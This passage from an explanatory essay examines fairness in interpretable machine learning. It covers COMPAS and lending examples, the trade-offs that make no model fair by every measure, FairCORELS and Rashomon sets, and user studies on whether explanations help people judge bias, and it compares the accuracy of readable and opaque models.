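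The argument continues. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (August 2026) applied three methods of causal analysis to the COMPAS dataset, and all three found bias against black and Hispanic people. The missing answers are a problem for any causal estimate from the public data, so the paper is unlikely to settle the argument. If Northpointe had published the formula, people could have looked up in 2016 how it uses age.

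### What a rule list leaves out

A reader can see immediately that the CORELS rule list uses sex, age and prior offences, but not race. Its first rule predicts a new charge for a 19-year-old man with a clean record, while the list predicts no new charge for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. Readers can see this difference without any data, though they may disagree about whether it is justified.

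Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, give a similar example from lending. They trained a scoring system on the records of credit card customers in Taiwan. It adds up a customer's points and predicts default if the total is more than 10. Late payment in each of two particular months adds 5 points, and being a woman adds 2. Anyone who reads the table of points can see that a woman who paid late in both months, and has no other points, is predicted to default with 12 points, while a man with the same record has 10 and is not.

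The CORELS list doesn't contain its error rates for each race. Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar error rates in Broward County. Rudin, Wang and Coker add that a very simple model based on age and prior offences is just as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. A few short rules that never mention race can therefore produce much the same racial disparity as COMPAS.

They also tested an even simpler model with a single rule: predict a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under. Among people with no new arrest, it wrongly flagged black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white ones. Among people with a new arrest, it missed white defendants about 10 points more often. This happened because the black defendants were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33. The model is about as easy to read as a model can be, but a reader can't learn the ages of the people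 in Broward County from its rule.

Rudin, Wang and Coker see this as a point in favour of readable models, because when age is the only input, everyone can see that the argument is about whether courts should use age. That is true, but somebody had to measure the gap before that argument could start.

### A lender's rule

An invented example makes it possible to follow all the numbers. A lender approves anyone whose income is above a certain threshold and who has not recently defaulted on a loan. A hundred people from each of two groups apply:

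| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 30 |
| Approved | 60 | 30 |
| Approved and would repay | 45 | 24 |
| Approved and would not repay | 15 | 6 |

The lender approves 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1, so the demographic parity gap is 30 points. Among people who would repay, it approves 45 of 50 in group 0 (90%) and 24 of 30 in group 1 (80%), so the equal opportunity gap is 10 points. Among people who would not repay, it approves 15 of 50 in group 0 (30%) and 6 of 70 in group 1 (about 9%), a gap of about 21 points. Both the 10-point and 21-point gaps violate equalised odds.

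None of these figures appears in the rule, so even a careful reading would not reveal them. If the lender opened a branch in a town where both groups had the same incomes and credit histories, the unchanged rule would approve them at equal rates. Group fairness depends on both the model and the population, so somebody has to measure it from the applicants' records, as with a black box.

Some lenders nevertheless judge models by their inputs. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) reports on interviews with people who check lending models for discrimination. One participant's firm often skipped the statistical tests. It was confident that it could defend an ordinary regression on standard credit data as common practice. The participant also said that "we're not sure what we would change" if a test did find a disparity. The lender in the example could also defend income and recent defaults as standard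 inputs, but without the tests it would never learn that it was approving one group twice as often as the other.

### Proxies

The lender's rule doesn't mention group membership, but income and credit history act as proxies for it. Of the 200 applicants, 90 pass, and 60 of those are in group 0. Learning that an applicant passed therefore raises the probability that she is in group 0 from one half to two thirds.

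Readers can recognise some proxies from general knowledge. Rudin, Wang and Coker object to a question in the COMPAS questionnaire about how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above the minimum wage, because it so plainly reflects socioeconomic status. Many people would also suspect postcode but not age, and it took data on the defendants to show that age was related to race in Broward County. Even when readers suspect a proxy, they can't tell from the rule how strong it is.

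Deleting every proxy is rarely a solution, because many proxies also help predict the outcome. Income, for example, helps predict whether a person can repay a loan, whichever group she belongs to. Rudin, Wang and Coker warn that without age and criminal history, there may be no useful predictors of re-arrest left. Courts would then have to rely on individual judges, whose reasoning nobody can inspect either.

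### Why no model is fair by every measure

A lender usually can't close all the gaps it has measured. Of the people this lender approves, 75% would repay in group 0 and 80% in group 1. Suppose it improves the rule so that, in both groups, 75% of the people it approves would repay and it approves 90% of the people who would repay. Group 0 already meets these targets. In group 1, the lender must now approve 27 of the 30 people who would repay. For those 27 to be 75% of approvals, it must approve 36 people in total, including 9 who would not repay. The lender would then approve 9 of the 70 people in group 1 who would not repay, or 13%, compared with 30% in group 0, which leaves a gap of 17 points.

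Chouldechova gives the general formula. Let *r* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the approval rate among those who would, *f* the approval rate among those who would not, and *v* the share of approved people who repay. Then

*f* = [*r* / (1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *t*.

The formula comes from counting approvals. In a group of *N* people, the lender correctly approves *rtN*, and for every correct approval there are (1 − *v*) / *v* mistaken ones. Dividing the number of mistaken approvals by the (1 − *r*)*N* people who would not repay gives *f*. If two groups have the same *v* and *t* but different *r*, they must also have different *f*, unless the lender approves nobody or makes no mistaken approvals.

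In Broward County, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants faced a new arrest. ProPublica compared error rates, which correspond to *f* and 1 − *t*, while Northpointe's defence was closer to *v*. The formula shows that both sides could be right. Chouldechova goes slightly too far in saying that a score which means the same for both groups must also have the same *v* for both, because one group might have more 9s and 10s among its high scores. Her error rates imply that about 63% of the black defendants whom COMPAS rated high risk faced a new arrest, and about 59% of the white ones. But these shares are close enough that, given the different rates of new arrest, the error rates were bound to differ widely.

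Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for models that give each person a probability. They consider three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group who get a score of, say, 0.7, 70% go on to repay.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
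- *Balance for the negative class*: people who would not repay have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups repay equally often. To see why, let *x* be the average score of people who would repay and *y* the average score of people who would not. The balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same for both groups. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to *r*, the share who repay, so

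*rx* + (1 − *r*)*y* = *r*, and therefore *y* / (1 − *x*) = *r* / (1 − *r*).

The left side of the second equation is the same for both groups, so if *r* differs between them, the equation can't hold for both. The only exception is when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which makes the division impossible because the model has predicted everyone's outcome with certainty. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold approximately only if *r* is nearly the same for both groups or the predictions are nearly perfect.

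The proof applies to any scores, whether they come from a rule list, a neural network or a human judge, so a lender can't avoid the conflict by choosing a more transparent design. The lender has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. Chouldechova suggests equalising error rates in some cases where a high score leads to a harsher penalty, but warns that equal overall rates can hide differences within smaller groups. Among Broward County defendants charged with misdemeanours, she still found considerable racial gaps in false alarms, even for those with few prior offences.

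### Adding fairness to the search

Advocates of readable models can reply that even if reading a model doesn't reveal these gaps, a simple model is easier to repair. In *Learning Fair Rule Lists*, Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues (2019) adapted CORELS for this purpose. Their version, FairCORELS, searches through rule lists in the same way, but a new list can become the best so far only if its fairness gap on the training data is below a limit the user sets. The algorithm may still extend a partial list that exceeds the limit, since later rules might reduce the gap.

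The user can choose among six fairness measures, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. FairCORELS needs each person's group to measure the gap, but the finished list doesn't use the group. Aïvodji and colleagues repeated the search with 60 different limits to see how much accuracy was lost with each reduction in the gap. They stopped each search once it had stored four million partial lists, so a FairCORELS list may lack the proof of optimality that CORELS provides.

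They tested it on data from the 1994 US census, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. These are two of the lists it found, with "high" and "low" standing for the predicted income:

| Rule | No fairness limit | Limit on the demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital gain of $5,119 or more: high | Capital gain of $5,119 or more: high |
| 2 | Single: low | Not in a professional occupation: low |
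| 3 | Private-sector job and bachelor's degree: high | Private-sector job and over 50 hours a week: low |
| 4 | Master's degree or doctorate: high | Aged 36 to 61: high |
| 5 | Capital loss of $1,882 to $1,978: high | Everyone else: low |
| 6 | Everyone else: low | |

The first list classifies 82.9% of people correctly and has a gap of 9.1 points between men and women. The second is slightly less accurate, at 80.1%, but its gap is much smaller, at 1.9 points. Yet neither list mentions sex, and someone who saw only the rules would struggle to say which was fairer.

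Reading the rules does show what the repair involved. The third rule in the second list predicts a low income for professionals who work more than 50 hours a week in the private sector, unless they have a large capital gain. This is a strange prediction for that group. Presumably the rule is there because it reduces the number of men with a high prediction, and a company that used the list to make decisions would have to defend the rule.

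The repair reduced accuracy more on the COMPAS data. Without a fairness limit, FairCORELS found a rule list that classified 68.1% of defendants correctly and had an equalised odds gap of 21.7 points, the sum of the gaps among people who did and did not reoffend. With a limit, the gap fell to 4.8 points and accuracy to 59.1%. In the similar data that Angelino and colleagues used, predicting no new charge for everyone would be right 54% of the time, so the limit removed most of the model's advantage over that simple prediction.

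The fairer list also treats some people oddly. It predicts that a 50-year-old with two prior offences will reoffend but that a 30-year-old with ten will not, when neither has a juvenile record. A judge who read the list would notice this, and might reject the list even though its error rates are more equal. This is probably the best argument for combining a fairness limit with a readable model, since a black box might contain equally odd compromises that nobody sees.

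The limit doesn't require a readable model. Aïvodji and colleagues compared FairCORELS with LAFTR, a method that trains a neural network to be fair. On the COMPAS data, LAFTR did better at demographic parity, but only FairCORELS produced models with very small gaps in equal opportunity and equalised odds. On the census data, the two did about equally well on demographic parity, and FairCORELS did better on the other two measures when the gaps were small.

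### Choosing among equally good models

A lender may not have to give up much accuracy at all, because there are often many models that are about equally accurate. Researchers call them the Rashomon set, after a phrase of the statistician Leo Breiman. If *L*(*h*) is the error of model *h* and *h*\* is the best model of its kind, the set contains every *h* with

*L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(*h*\*) + *ε*,

where *ε* is the extra error that the user will accept. These models can treat individuals very differently. If two models are each wrong about 10% of people, they may be wrong about different people, and can then disagree about as many as 20%.

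*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) was the first to list the entire set for small decision trees on real data. *TimberTrek* (2022), a tool for browsing such sets, used that method to find 1,365 trees of about equal accuracy for the COMPAS data, of which 33 used neither age nor sex. The number of trees depends heavily on the data and the settings. In *Falling Trees* (2026), the same method found an average of 426 trees for the COMPAS data, 4,142 for another set of re-arrest records and 5 for another dataset.

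Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that this variety lets people insist on properties such as fairness without losing performance. A court that doesn't want to use age or sex can pick out the 33 trees by reading them, but it would still have to measure their error rates by race, since any of them could have a large gap.

Listing every model is often impossible and may be unnecessary. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) found that a representative sample may be enough to identify an accurate and fair rule set. Other methods search directly for the fairest model. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova designed one for situations like the lender's, where nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and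 tried it on real credit data. Their method works if the past decisions depended only on information in the records.

The search for a fairer model has to be deliberate. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) found in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* that a model picked at random from the Rashomon set is usually much less fair than the fairest one in it. Their set is unrealistically large because it includes every possible way of assigning a yes or no to each person, even those no learning algorithm would produce, so a lender should expect a smaller improvement from searching. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) also warns against choosing at random, and studies how arbitrary it is for a person's prediction to depend on which good model someone happened to choose.

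American law gives companies a reason to search for less discriminatory models. As Dai and colleagues explain, a lender whose model approves one group less often can defend it as a business necessity, but may still lose in court if someone finds an equally effective model that discriminates less. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that courts can't decide what counts as such an alternative from numbers alone, and will also have to consider what is reasonable. They find mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a company can search for one, but describe these limits as weak.

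### When short models are less fair

Keeping a model small enough to read can also limit how fair it can be. Langlade and colleagues trained scoring systems on samples of 500 people, with a limit on the number of inputs, and calculated the largest and smallest demographic parity gaps possible while staying close to the best accuracy. With a limit of 15 and almost no loss of accuracy, a lender using the credit card data could choose among systems that ranged from predicting default 16 percentage points more often for women to predicting it 6 percentage points more often for men.

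With at most 9 terms and a somewhat larger loss of accuracy, the range was from 12 points to 1 point against women. Langlade and colleagues say that discrimination against women is then "certifiably inevitable". That is too strong, because the 1-point figure is an average over five samples with a standard deviation of 11 points, so at least one sample must have allowed a system that favoured women. The COMPAS result is clearer. When they limited systems to 5 terms, even the most equal one predicted reoffending about 19 points more often for African Americans than for everyone else.

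The effect depends on the fairness measure. On the census data, every system with fewer than 20 terms predicted high incomes less often for women than for men, but some of these systems favoured women on equal opportunity. The effect also depends on the kind of model. Langlade and colleagues repeated the work on the credit card data with decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees whose branches can rejoin, and always found some that favoured women and some that favoured men. But these diagrams are considerably harder to read, because each branching point is a weighted sum of many inputs.

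## Do explanations help people judge fairness correctly?

Reading a model doesn't reveal its approval rates, but an explanation might still help an applicant recognize whether a lender discriminates. Some experiments measure whether an explanation makes people feel that a model is fair, while others measure whether it helps them distinguish fair models from unfair ones, which they must be able to do for their trust to be warranted.

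An invented example shows why a rise in trust isn't enough. Suppose half of all lending models are fair, and people who get no explanation trust 60% of the fair models and 60% of the unfair ones. One kind of explanation raises both figures to 80%. People feel better, but a model they trust is still as likely to be unfair as fair. Another kind leads people to trust 70% of the fair models and 40% of the unfair ones. They now trust fewer models overall (55%), but 64% of the models they trust are fair. In general, if a share *p* of models is fair, and people trust a share *s* of the fair ones and a share *u* of the unfair ones, then

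Pr(fair | trusted) = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*u*].

For a given *p*, the result depends only on the ratio of *s* to *u*, so an explanation that changes both by the same proportion gives no extra justification. Researchers can estimate this ratio only if they show people both a fair model and an unfair one, and not every experiment does.

### What makes a decision feel fair

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote fictional cases in which a computer refused someone a loan or a promotion, denied them cheap car insurance, froze their bank account or moved them off an overbooked flight. They explained the decisions in four styles, all of them model-agnostic:

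- *Input influence* lists the inputs and how strongly each counted for or against the person.
- *Sensitivity* describes what would have changed the decision, such as a higher income.
- *Case-based* explanation describes the most similar person in the training data and what happened to them.
- *Demographic* explanation gives the outcomes of people of the same age, sex or occupation.

In one experiment, 325 people each judged 12 cases, seeing either the same style of explanation each time or no explanation. The style mostly made no significant difference to how fair they found the decisions. In another, 65 people saw all four styles used for the same applicant, as if four lenders had each rejected him. Style did matter here, and people judged decisions with case-based explanations least fair. Binns and colleagues suggest that people get used to a style they see repeatedly and pay more attention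 to the facts of the case. Applicants usually deal with one lender at a time, so the first experiment is probably closer to their situation.

Some of the 19 people the researchers interviewed objected to judging anyone by statistics about other people. A lender can't answer that objection by changing the style of its explanations. The experiments also could not show whether anybody judged the decisions correctly, because no real model had made them.

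Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, used a real model and varied the amount of information. They took 480 home loan applications and used 70% of them to train a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees. From the other 30% they picked applicants whom the model had rejected. They then collected 397 usable responses from people who each read about two of these applicants. Each group saw everything the previous group saw and something more. People rated from 1 to 5 how adequately the lender had informed them and how trustworthy the decision system was:

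| Information | Adequately informed | Trustworthy | Wanted more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the lender refused the loan | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| Also the inputs and the applicant's values | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| Also a ranking of the inputs by importance | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| Also three changes that would have led to approval | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

Trust rose by half a point when people received more information about the same model. Schoeffer and colleagues did not measure how fair the model was, partly because definitions of fairness conflict. The ratings therefore don't show whether the extra information corrected some unjustified suspicion of a fair model or led people to trust a discriminatory model they should have doubted.

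The information also had little to do with group fairness. It showed that the model used gender, which came last in the ranking. But the ranking was based on how much accuracy the model lost when one input at a time was scrambled, so it doesn't show whether the model approves women less often than men. One participant thought it unfair to use gender at all, and complained that even the fullest explanation did not reveal how much gender affected the outcome.

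The increase in trust seems to have come from feeling well informed. Among people who felt equally well informed, more information was associated with slightly lower trust. In their literature review, *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) note that explanations can fail to raise trust when they contain too much information or the wrong kind. Still, in the dissertation *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making* (2023), Schoeffer warns that designers could exploit the effect seen in the loan experiment to win vulnerable people's trust for problematic systems.

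### Telling a biased model from a fairer one

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing discernment, and it used readable models. The researchers trained two logistic regressions on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending from race, age, the degree of the charge, prior convictions and juvenile convictions. In the model trained on the raw data, being African American had a weight of 0.177 towards reoffending. The researchers trained the other model on data they had adjusted to reduce bias, and its weight for race was −0.036, close to zero. The two models were about equally accurate, at 67.1% and 67.6%.

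The researchers recruited 160 people online. Each person saw only one of the two models and one of the four explanation styles. A program now generated the explanations from the model itself. In the input influence style, strings of plus and minus signs represented the model's weights, so this group came close to reading the model. Everyone rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made its prediction for each of six defendants. For two of the six, the raw-data model would have predicted the opposite if the defendant had been of the other race.

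On average, people judged in the right direction, rating the adjusted model as fairer than the raw one and giving lower ratings in cases where race could change the prediction. They distinguished those cases best with sensitivity explanations, where they could read directly that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction. People who saw the weights did less well because they had to calculate for themselves whether race was enough to change the prediction for that defendant. A one-sentence sensitivity explanation may therefore be more useful to an individual applicant than the whole model.

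People's existing opinions also affected their ratings. A third of the participants thought using race to predict crime was fair, or neither fair nor unfair, and they did not rate the raw model as less fair than the adjusted one. They may have understood the explanation but not minded what it revealed. People who already trusted machine learning gave particularly high fairness ratings when they saw how the model worked as a whole.

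The experiment made the problem easier to find than usual. Race could change the prediction for only 23 of about 1,000 defendants in the test data, but such cases made up a third of those each participant saw. A real defendant who received one explanation would probably not be among the 23, and would see no sign that race could change a prediction. Dodge and colleagues also gave every participant explanations, so they could compare explanation styles with each other but not with giving no explanation.

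The participants were right that the adjusted model was fairer in the sense that it relied less on race. This does not mean that its error rates were also more equal. Nobody asked the participants to judge error rates, and the sensitivity explanations would not have helped them do so.

### Why readers miss mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can read a model notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight inputs. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only its predictions. For nearly all the apartments, every version gave the same rounded prediction, so differences in behaviour came from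 how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict, so they had understood it. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who were given the eight-input model as a black box. Both groups would have done better, on average, by accepting their model's predictions.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, even though they are much less useful with only one bedroom, so its prediction was too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake *less* than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in the second experiment, which used prices reduced to typical American levels.

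Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights no longer did worse. In the fourth, those who saw the weights did worse again unless a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

These experiments did not involve discrimination, and a short rule list may be less distracting than a column of weights. But the results weaken one argument for readable models, that people will notice when a model treats someone oddly. A judge using the FairCORELS list that clears a 30-year-old with ten prior offences could be too focused on the rules to notice that the result makes little sense.

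Reading the model did help the researchers. They found the troublesome apartments by looking at the weight on bathrooms and working out where it would mislead, which would have been harder with a black box. Perhaps explanations mainly help people who are looking for faults. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on ai systems during decision-making* supports this idea with experiments in which explanations made people less likely to accept an AI's mistakes. According to the paper, people weigh whether engaging with an explanation is worth the effort. An applicant who has just been refused a mortgage has more reason to make that effort than someone earning $2.50 for an online task.

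### Suspicion without better judgement

People can notice that a model may be biased and still be unable to correct it. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023) studied people who had the final say over an AI's recommendations. The participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The AI mistook some female professors for teachers and some male teachers for professors. The explanations highlighted words relevant to the occupation for some participants and words associated with gender for others.

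The explanations changed how fair people thought the AI was, and this was related to how often they followed it. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a McCombs School of Business news article about the research, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. But these overrides were no more accurate than the others, and the explanations did not help people tell the AI's correct recommendations from its wrong ones.

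This kind of suspicion can make decisions less accurate. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 biographies right, and a suspicious reader overrides ten of its recommendations without being able to tell which are wrong. On average, she will change eight correct answers to wrong ones and fix two wrong ones, so the number of correct answers falls from 80 to 74.

The effect on fairness is harder to predict, because it depends on which of the AI's recommendations a person overrides. Someone who mostly reverses cases in which the AI called a woman a teacher may narrow the gap between men and women while making more mistakes. Schoeffer's dissertation reports that explanations had opposite effects on the fairness of people's decisions, depending on whether they disclosed the use of sensitive information such as gender. The words the model highlighted therefore affected how fair the decisions were, even though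 people had not become better at judging individual cases.

### When better understanding lowers trust

A good explanation can also make people less trusting. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) found that the better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it.

Researchers trained a black-box model on census data to recommend who should get a loan. It used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and it recommended loans for 24% of men but only 1.4% of women. The researchers then ran eleven surveys with 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each person saw seven recommendations with a post-hoc explanation, shown as a chart or table. One of the seven compared a man and a woman who were identical in everything but sex, and the model recommended a loan for only one of them.

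In the first six surveys, the researchers compared existing tools, including LIME and SHAP. They tested comprehension by asking what the model would decide, which input mattered most and which inputs favoured each answer. People scored higher when the chart showed each input's contribution than when they had to infer it from graphs. Comprehension had a fairly weak negative correlation with trust (−0.28).

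Perceived bias accounted for the link between comprehension and trust. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.63 points of trust per point of comprehension. Comprehension had no significant effect on trust once the researchers controlled for perceived bias.

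People may have distrusted the model because they correctly saw that it treated women worse, in which case the explanations worked. Or people may become more suspicious of any model once they see how it reaches its decisions, in which case fair lenders would lose trust too. The first six surveys don't show which is true, because everyone in them saw the same biased model.

Kaufman and colleagues went on to run three controlled experiments. They report the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary:

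1. They added explicit values to a chart of the biased model. Comprehension rose by 0.68, perceived bias rose by 0.22 and trust fell by 0.26.
2. They showed some people the biased model and others a fairer one, using the same easily understood display. The fairer model had to recommend loans at nearly equal rates to men and women, and to older and younger people. Perceived bias was 0.33 lower for this model and trust was 0.44 higher.
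3. They showed the same biased model in two displays that people understood almost equally well. One display was simpler, while the other also let people explore how each input affected the prediction. Perceived bias was 0.27 lower with the more complicated display and trust was 0.20 higher.

The second experiment supports the first reading. People trusted the fairer model more than the biased one, rather than distrusting every model they understood. But the difference was modest. As a rough guide, if the scores followed a bell curve, a random person who saw the fairer model would report more trust than a random person who saw the biased one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

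In the third experiment, changing the display lowered perceived bias nearly as much as making the model fairer did, and raised trust nearly half as much. A lender could therefore gain a good part of the trust that a fairer model would bring by redesigning its charts without changing the model.

The study also did not test whether better explanations improve discernment. The first experiment changed the explanation but used only the biased model, and the second changed the model but used only one display. Researchers would need to show both models with both good and poor explanations, then see whether good explanations increase the difference in trust between the models. Given the other results, it's plausible that they would.

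People also trusted the model much more when they expected it to give them a loan, or when they agreed that it should refuse them. The combined effect was 1.26 standard deviations, almost three times the effect of the fairer model. This is a correlation, and people may agree with a decision partly because they trust the model. Still, a lender that surveyed only its successful applicants would probably overestimate how much applicants trust its model.

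Some people made the opposite mistake and called even the fairer model discriminatory just because its inputs included sex and age. All 19 non-binary participants considered whichever model they saw discriminatory, perhaps because the data recognised only two sexes. A few of these judgements may reflect a different idea of fairness rather than a misunderstanding, since someone who thinks a lender should never ask about sex will still object when approval rates are equal.

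### Which findings apply to readable models?

Most of this evidence concerns post-hoc explanations. Only Dodge et al. and Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al. used models that a person could read, and only Dodge et al. varied how biased the model was. The direct evidence that readable models help people judge fairness therefore comes mainly from 160 people and a regression with five inputs. None of these experiments used a rule list.

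Some of the other results probably apply to additive models too, because an additive model's explanation of a single decision looks much like a SHAP chart, with a contribution for each input. The additive model's contributions are exact, but an applicant can't see that by looking at them. She is likely to react similarly to both displays at first, including by tending to trust a fuller explanation or overlook bias in a complicated one.

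Claims about the benefits of explanation are often much broader than this evidence supports. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2023), Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues reviewed 175 papers and identified seven typical claims about explanations and fairness. In a workshop version, *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of XAI* (2023), they urge researchers to specify which kind of explanation helps whom to achieve which kind of fairness. Schoeffer's dissertation, which includes a similar review, concludes that many of the hoped-for benefits lack theoretical or empirical support. Schoeffer and Kühl worked on both the survey and the loan and biography experiments, so the survey isn't independent of them, but the advice to be specific is still useful.

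Dodge and colleagues have evidence that sensitivity explanations help people who object to the use of race recognise cases where race could change the prediction. Kaufman and colleagues have evidence that explicit charts help non-experts notice when a model relies on sex. Neither result shows that applicants can judge whether a lender satisfies equal opportunity.

Both studies also named the protected attribute in the explanation. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) addresses the harder problem of proxies, where people may see the input that causes the bias without realising it is linked to a protected attribute. With the one-rule model that predicts a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under, a 22-year-old black defendant would learn from a sensitivity explanation that the prediction would have been different if he were 25. The explanation is true and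 easy to understand, but it would not show him that the rule wrongly flags black defendants more often than white ones.

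## Is an explainable design tied to one kind of model?

Every explainable design is tied to a particular kind of model, but for a lender with an ordinary table of applicants this is mostly a matter of cost. When Toreini and colleagues call such designs model-specific, they could mean any of three things:

- **Limited data.** A design works only with certain kinds of data, so some organisations can't use it.
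- **No common scale.** Nobody can compare the explanations that two different designs give, so a regulator can't use them to rank two lenders.
- **Expiry.** The explanation lapses when the lender replaces the model.

The complaint that explainable designs are tied to one kind of model began as a complaint about methods for explaining black boxes. In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) described the explanation methods of the time as "mostly hard-wired with specific models". They mainly meant methods that reconstruct an explanation for a black box. Such a method might turn a neural network into a decision tree but be useless for any other kind of model. They wanted a single method that would work on all of them. A rule list doesn't need such a method because the list is already the explanation, so for transparent-by-design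 models the complaint has to be about the design itself.

### What data does each design need?

The designs differ a good deal in what they ask of a lender:

| Design | Data it needs | What the lender would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list (CORELS) | Yes-or-no conditions | Cut-offs for age, income and other numbers |
| Additive model | A table with meaningful columns | Its existing records |
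| Concept bottleneck | Cases labelled with concepts as well as outcomes | Expert judgements about past applicants |
| Prototype network (ProtoPNet) | Images | A version redesigned for tables |

Dividing numbers such as income into bands easily gets around the restriction on rule lists, though the choice of bands can change which list CORELS finds. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that the best-known algorithm for optimal decision trees also needs yes-or-no inputs. They compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, but left out problems with more than two possible categories, partly because some of the methods couldn't handle them. Most of the methods also can't handle missing entries, which are common in lenders' records, so they deleted the columns and rows that contained them.

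An explainable design is tied to one kind of model in this sense, but so is an opaque one. A network built for photographs can't process a table of loan applications without a redesign. Some cryptographic proofs of fairness are also limited to certain models. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) derives its bounds on unfairness for logistic regression and deep neural networks. A lender with a table can use a rule list or an additive model, and this is a drawback only if another model would predict much better.

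### Do readable models predict as well as opaque ones?

A lender does not need a design that also works on x-rays if a readable model predicts as well as any other on the lender's task. This is the main reply to the objection that explainable designs are tied to one kind of model. Researchers can test whether the readable model predicts as well by comparing models on the same data.

Most comparisons use a measure called AUC. Take one random person who defaulted and one who repaid. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the defaulter the higher risk score. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. These are results from two studies published in 2026, one on heart attacks and one on loans:

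| Model | Can people read it? | AUC, heart attacks | AUC, loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes, if it has few inputs | 0.841 | 0.715 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes, with some effort | 0.843 | Not tested |
| CatBoost | No | 0.844 | 0.750 |
| Best tabular foundation model | No | 0.844 | 0.764 |

CatBoost adds up the outputs of a long series of decision trees. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network already trained on many tables, often artificial ones. The user gives it a table of past cases with known outcomes, and it predicts the outcomes of new cases without further training.

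The heart attack results come from *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a survey of 442,067 Americans to test how well ten models could identify people who reported having had a heart attack, given 37 other facts about each person. All ten models scored within 0.0045 of each other. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any shortfall of less than 0.005 as unimportant, and by that standard the explainable boosting machine was as good as every other model. It was also much faster, taking 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, compared with 19 minutes for the best foundation model.

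The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Adding two inputs, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, raised the AUC of every model by about 0.05. But these inputs are often consequences of a heart attack, so they would do little to help find people whose condition doctors had missed. Many published models still include them. An organisation might therefore choose an opaque model for a high published score that was inflated by a mistake in the data.

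The results for loans are less favourable. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records. Given 1,000 pairs of borrowers, one who defaulted and one who repaid, the best foundation model, TabPFN-3, would rank the defaulter as riskier in about 764 pairs, and logistic regression in about 715. That difference is large enough to cost a lender money. TabPFN-3's advantage over CatBoost was smaller, and a statistical test gave a 43% probability that the two were practically equivalent.

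This doesn't settle the matter for the lender, because Baesens and colleagues tested no additive model, rule list or single decision tree. An additive model can fit curves, while logistic regression can fit only straight lines, so it might well do better. Their results don't show how much of the gap it could close.

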